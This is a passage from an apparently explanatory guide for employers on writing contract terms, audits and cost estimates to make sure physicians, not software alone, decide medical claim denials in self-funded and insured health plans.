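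The quoted words on competence come from California's statute. Their flexibility helps when an urgent request arrives on a weekend, but it also lets an administrator claim that almost any physician is competent. Requiring a matching specialty is easier to check but more expensive, so the table lists it only for care where a mistake is most serious.

The ban on quotas should prohibit a pace that makes it impossible for reviewers to read the cases, while still letting the administrator count finished cases to plan its staffing. The employer also has to look at how it pays the administrator. If it pays a share of the money saved on claims, the administrator gains from denials whatever the contract says about individual reviewers.

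Several of these terms have precedents in the North Carolina State Health Plan's *Third Party Administrative Services* (2026), a request for bids to run a self-funded government plan, outside ERISA, with more than 750,000 members. It required 60 days' notice, or as much as was practical, of process changes affecting the plan's financial transactions, and at least ten years of accessible claims history. An employer can ask for the same notice when a model changes. Ten years is also a sensible period for keeping logs, because participants can have six years or more to sue over a fiduciary breach.

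The same document included a question for bidders about whether each computer system that would handle the plan's restricted data used generative AI. That question would not cover fixed rules and predictive models, so an employer should ask which systems can cause a denial.

The contract should also cover how software selects requests for human review. *Health plan administrators should consider AI guardrails*, advice from the benefits consultant Mercer, describes *Ryan v. UnitedHealth Group*, a class action that a federal appeals court revived. The company used an algorithm to assess patients' progress and refer cases to clinicians for review, but only for mental health and substance use claims. The patients argue that this was stricter than its treatment of other medical claims. The alleged harm therefore came partly from sending cases to human review. The contract should require the administrator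 to report, for each type of care, the share of requests that software sends to reviewers and the share those reviewers deny.

### What happens after a breach

McDermott Will & Schulte recommends performance guarantees and indemnities for AI failures. A performance guarantee reduces the administrator's fee if it misses a target. An indemnity requires the administrator to cover the employer's losses, such as the cost of a lawsuit. Fisher Phillips suggests adding a term under which any use of AI counts as the vendor's assurance that the tool complies with the law and is fit for its purpose.

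An indemnity protects the employer only if the administrator can pay it. Lathrop GPM reports that many insurers are adding broad AI exclusions to policies that cover professional mistakes. A small administrator could promise to cover an AI failure and then find that its own insurer won't cover it. The employer should ask to see the administrator's policy, including any exclusions.

Sometimes the employer chooses the tool. Lathrop GPM notes that administrators often use software their clients require, and that patients typically sue the company that issued the denial. An administrator required to use a tool can fairly ask the employer for its test results and for protection against its failures. The contract should make whichever side selected the software responsible for providing both.

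### Checking whether reviewers decide

A fiduciary has a continuing duty to monitor the administrator, and four measures can help. Suppose a plan issues 2,000 medical denials a year and expects a physician to spend about 15 minutes reviewing each one.

Time per review is the easiest measure to collect. The reviews should take about 500 hours. If the logs total 60 hours, or less than two minutes per review, the physicians cannot have read most of the records. The employer should ask for the number of reviews that took under two minutes as well as the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of very short ones. Long times are much weaker evidence that a physician read the record, since a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

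The rate at which reviewers disagree with the software does not by itself show whether the software is accurate or reviewers are deferring to it out of automation bias. Comparing rates across models and reviewers is more useful. Someone should look at the files if a new model proposes twice as many denials and reviewers still reject 2%, or if one physician overturns 6% of proposals and a colleague with similar cases overturns none. The employer should not set a target for disagreement, because reviewers could meet it by overturning denials at random.

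An outside physician can estimate the error rate by deciding a random sample of files again without knowing the original result. The sample has to include some approvals, or the physician will know that every file was a denial. A second specialist should settle disagreements, because the outside physician can be wrong too. Both should see only the records that the first reviewer had or could have requested.

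Suppose the re-review covers 200 denials and finds 20 of them wrong. The error rate is then about 10%, plus or minus roughly four percentage points, which suggests about 200 wrongful denials among the 2,000. If the logs show that the plan's reviewers overturned another 40 of the software's proposals, and all 40 corrections were right, the reviewers caught about 40 of 240 errors, or one in six. That share can't be calculated from the 2% disagreement rate alone.

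A re-review sample of 200 will include few patients with any one rare condition, so the auditor should choose extra files from patients with such conditions and report those results separately. Re-review also cannot recover facts missing from the records.

Reversals on appeal are useful mainly as individual cases. If patients appealed at the HealthCare.gov rate of about three per thousand, 30,000 denials of all kinds would produce only about 90 appeals, which is too few and too unrepresentative to measure the error rate. Someone should still read every reversal to see whether the doctor sent new records or the first reviewer missed something already in the file. Several misses of the same kind may point to a misread plan term or a faulty summary.

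Standard claims audits may not catch wrongful denials. North Carolina's request for bids required quarterly audits of a random sample chosen by the plan's own auditor, which is a good model for independence. But it defined payment accuracy as the share of paid claims that were paid in the correct amount. If an administrator paid 270 of 300 sampled claims correctly and denied the other 30, ten of them wrongly, its payment accuracy would be 100%. An employer should separately measure the share of sampled denials that the plan's terms and the patient's records support.

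### An illustration of the cost

A hypothetical self-funded plan has 20,000 members and issues 30,000 denials a year, not counting copayments and other cost-sharing.

| Reviewer | Denials | Time for each | Total hours | Hourly cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2,000 | 15 minutes | 500 | $150 | $75,000 |
| Claims examiner | 28,000 | 2 minutes | 933 | $40 | $37,333 |
| Total | 30,000 | | 1,433 | | $112,333 |

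The cost is about $112,000 a year, or $5.60 a member. A blind re-review of 200 denials and 100 approvals, at half an hour each and the same physician rate, would add $22,500, or about $1.13 a member.

Published figures can replace some of the assumptions, though none comes from self-funded plans. If each member submits ten claims, the plan handles 200,000. At the 16% denial rate in the NAIC's national summary, it would deny 32,000, close to the number in the illustration. At the 4% rate the insurers' trade association estimated, it would deny 8,000, and the reviews would cost about $30,000 with the same mix of cases.

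The share of denials that need a physician matters more. HealthCare.gov insurers attributed 5% of their in-network denials to medical necessity. At that rate, this plan would have 1,500 such denials, and the total cost would fall to about $94,000. But many denials labeled "administrative" or "other" may involve medical judgment. If 10,000 of the plan's 30,000 denials needed a physician, the cost would be about $402,000, or $20 a member. Before agreeing on a price, an employer should therefore have someone sort a sample of its own denials by whether they need a physician.

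The review times and hourly rates are assumptions. Two minutes is enough to check a date or a duplicate bill, but not to decide whether a stepchild is a dependent. If 3,000 of the examiners' cases took 15 minutes each instead of two, the total would rise by $26,000. Specialists may also charge far more than $150 an hour, and doubling that rate would bring the total to about $187,000.

The illustration leaves out mistaken approvals, which would add to the cost. But an employer might pay less than the total, because several large companies say their physicians already decide every medical denial. If so, the employer's fee already covers much of the $75,000. An administrator that asks for the full amount should explain what its physicians do now.

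### Employers' concern about compliance costs

Large employers have warned about the cost of AI rules. ERIC's *AI in HR Benefits*, published in December 2025, calls for policies that avoid "costly compliance burdens" and lists the conflict between state and federal rules among its main concerns. The paper does not estimate the cost or discuss claim denials. ERIC's members typically have more than 10,000 employees, often in many states, so its concern about conflicting rules is reasonable.

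An employer that writes its own requirement avoids most of that conflict, because one procedure can cover every worker in a self-funded plan. The requirement also fits ERIC's suggestion that regulation depend on risk, so that employers can keep using low-risk tools. Software could still find records, answer members' questions and approve routine scans.

A stronger objection is that the paperwork takes time, and a benefits department may have only two or three people. Someone has to negotiate the terms, read the audit results and follow up on breaches. An employer can limit this work by asking for one report a year on the four measures and looking further only when a result is unusual.

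### When the deadline is near

The human review in the illustration is manageable within the 15 days that federal rules allow for an ordinary request, although administrators may say it will make them miss deadlines. The 2,000 medical denials a year come to about eight per working day, or two hours of a physician's time.

Qualified reviewers are harder to find for urgent requests in unusual specialties. The contract should require an on-call physician and state what happens if nobody qualified is available within 72 hours. For low-risk care, the administrator could approve the request. For a dangerous or very expensive treatment, the on-call physician could decide with whatever specialist advice is available, and the log should record that the physician's specialty didn't match the request. The administrator should not be able to send an automatic denial just because time is running out.

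### Small employers and standard contracts

An employer with 200 workers cannot rewrite a national insurer's contract, and even a very large plan may not get the terms it wants. North Carolina's State Health Plan required bidders to accept its general terms "without exception" and to meet every minimum requirement. *State Health Plan Announces New Procurement* (North Carolina Department of State Treasurer, 2026) reports that no bid did, so the plan canceled the process in April 2026. The bids may have failed for reasons unrelated to claims review. After a second procurement, the plan's board approved a contract with Blue Cross NC in July (North Carolina Department of State Treasurer, 2026).

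A small employer can keep the standard contract and ask for a one-page addendum that takes precedence over it. Insurers use this method with their own vendors. Cambia Health Solutions' *Medicare Compliance Addendum* (2025) applies to companies that help run Medicare plans and overrides the main agreement wherever the two conflict. An administrator's staff may already know how to work under such an addendum.

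If the employer can get only three terms, it should ask for these:

- A physician reads the records before any denial based on medical judgment.
- The administrator keeps the logs.
- An outside reviewer can examine a sample of denials.

Even an employer with little bargaining power can point out that insurance executives have said in public that AI never denies care, and ask the administrator to put the same statement in the contract. The administrator would be agreeing to do what it says it already does. Lathrop GPM advises administrators to document human decisions and secure records of how often people override their tools, because courts may demand that evidence. These records would help the administrator defend itself.

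Fisher Phillips reports that contracts with pharmacy benefit managers increasingly authorize AI very broadly and leave its use largely to the vendor. An employer that signs such a standard contract unchanged may have agreed to automated drug denials without discussing them. Drug benefits often have their own contract, so the addendum has to cover that contract too.

A small plan is at least easy to audit. At the rates in the illustration, a plan with 200 members would have about 20 medical denials a year. An outside physician could read all of them in ten hours for $1,500, or $7.50 a member, if the administrator will release the files. The employer would learn little about the administrator's overall error rate, but it would know whether its own members had received a proper decision.

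If the administrator refuses every term, the employer should keep the refusal in writing, compare other companies and avoid promising members a physician's decision.

### What an employer with an insured plan can request

An employer with an insured plan has little power over the policy's wording, but it can ask questions before renewal, while the insurer still wants the business. Mercer advises plans to ask insurers as well as administrators how they use AI, and to keep an inventory of the answers. The employer can request:

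- a written statement of who decides medical denials, and whether that person reads the patient's records first
- a list of the denials that software issues without review by a person
- confirmation that the insurer applies its state's human-review law, if there is one, to the employer's policy
- the number of denials, appeals and reversals for the group, or for similar groups if the employer is too small for useful figures
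- notice when the insurer introduces a tool that can affect denials

An employer with workers in several states can also ask the insurer to apply the strictest state's review standard to everyone the policy covers. The insurer may refuse, or it may agree because one procedure is simpler to run.

The employer should check the insurer's answers against the policy and the summary it gives workers. If the summary promises a physician's decision but the insurer will confirm only "clinical review", the employer should have the insurer correct the wording or change the practice before the next enrollment period. The employer can also give workers contact details for the state insurance regulator, which can demand logs that an insurer will not show an employer.
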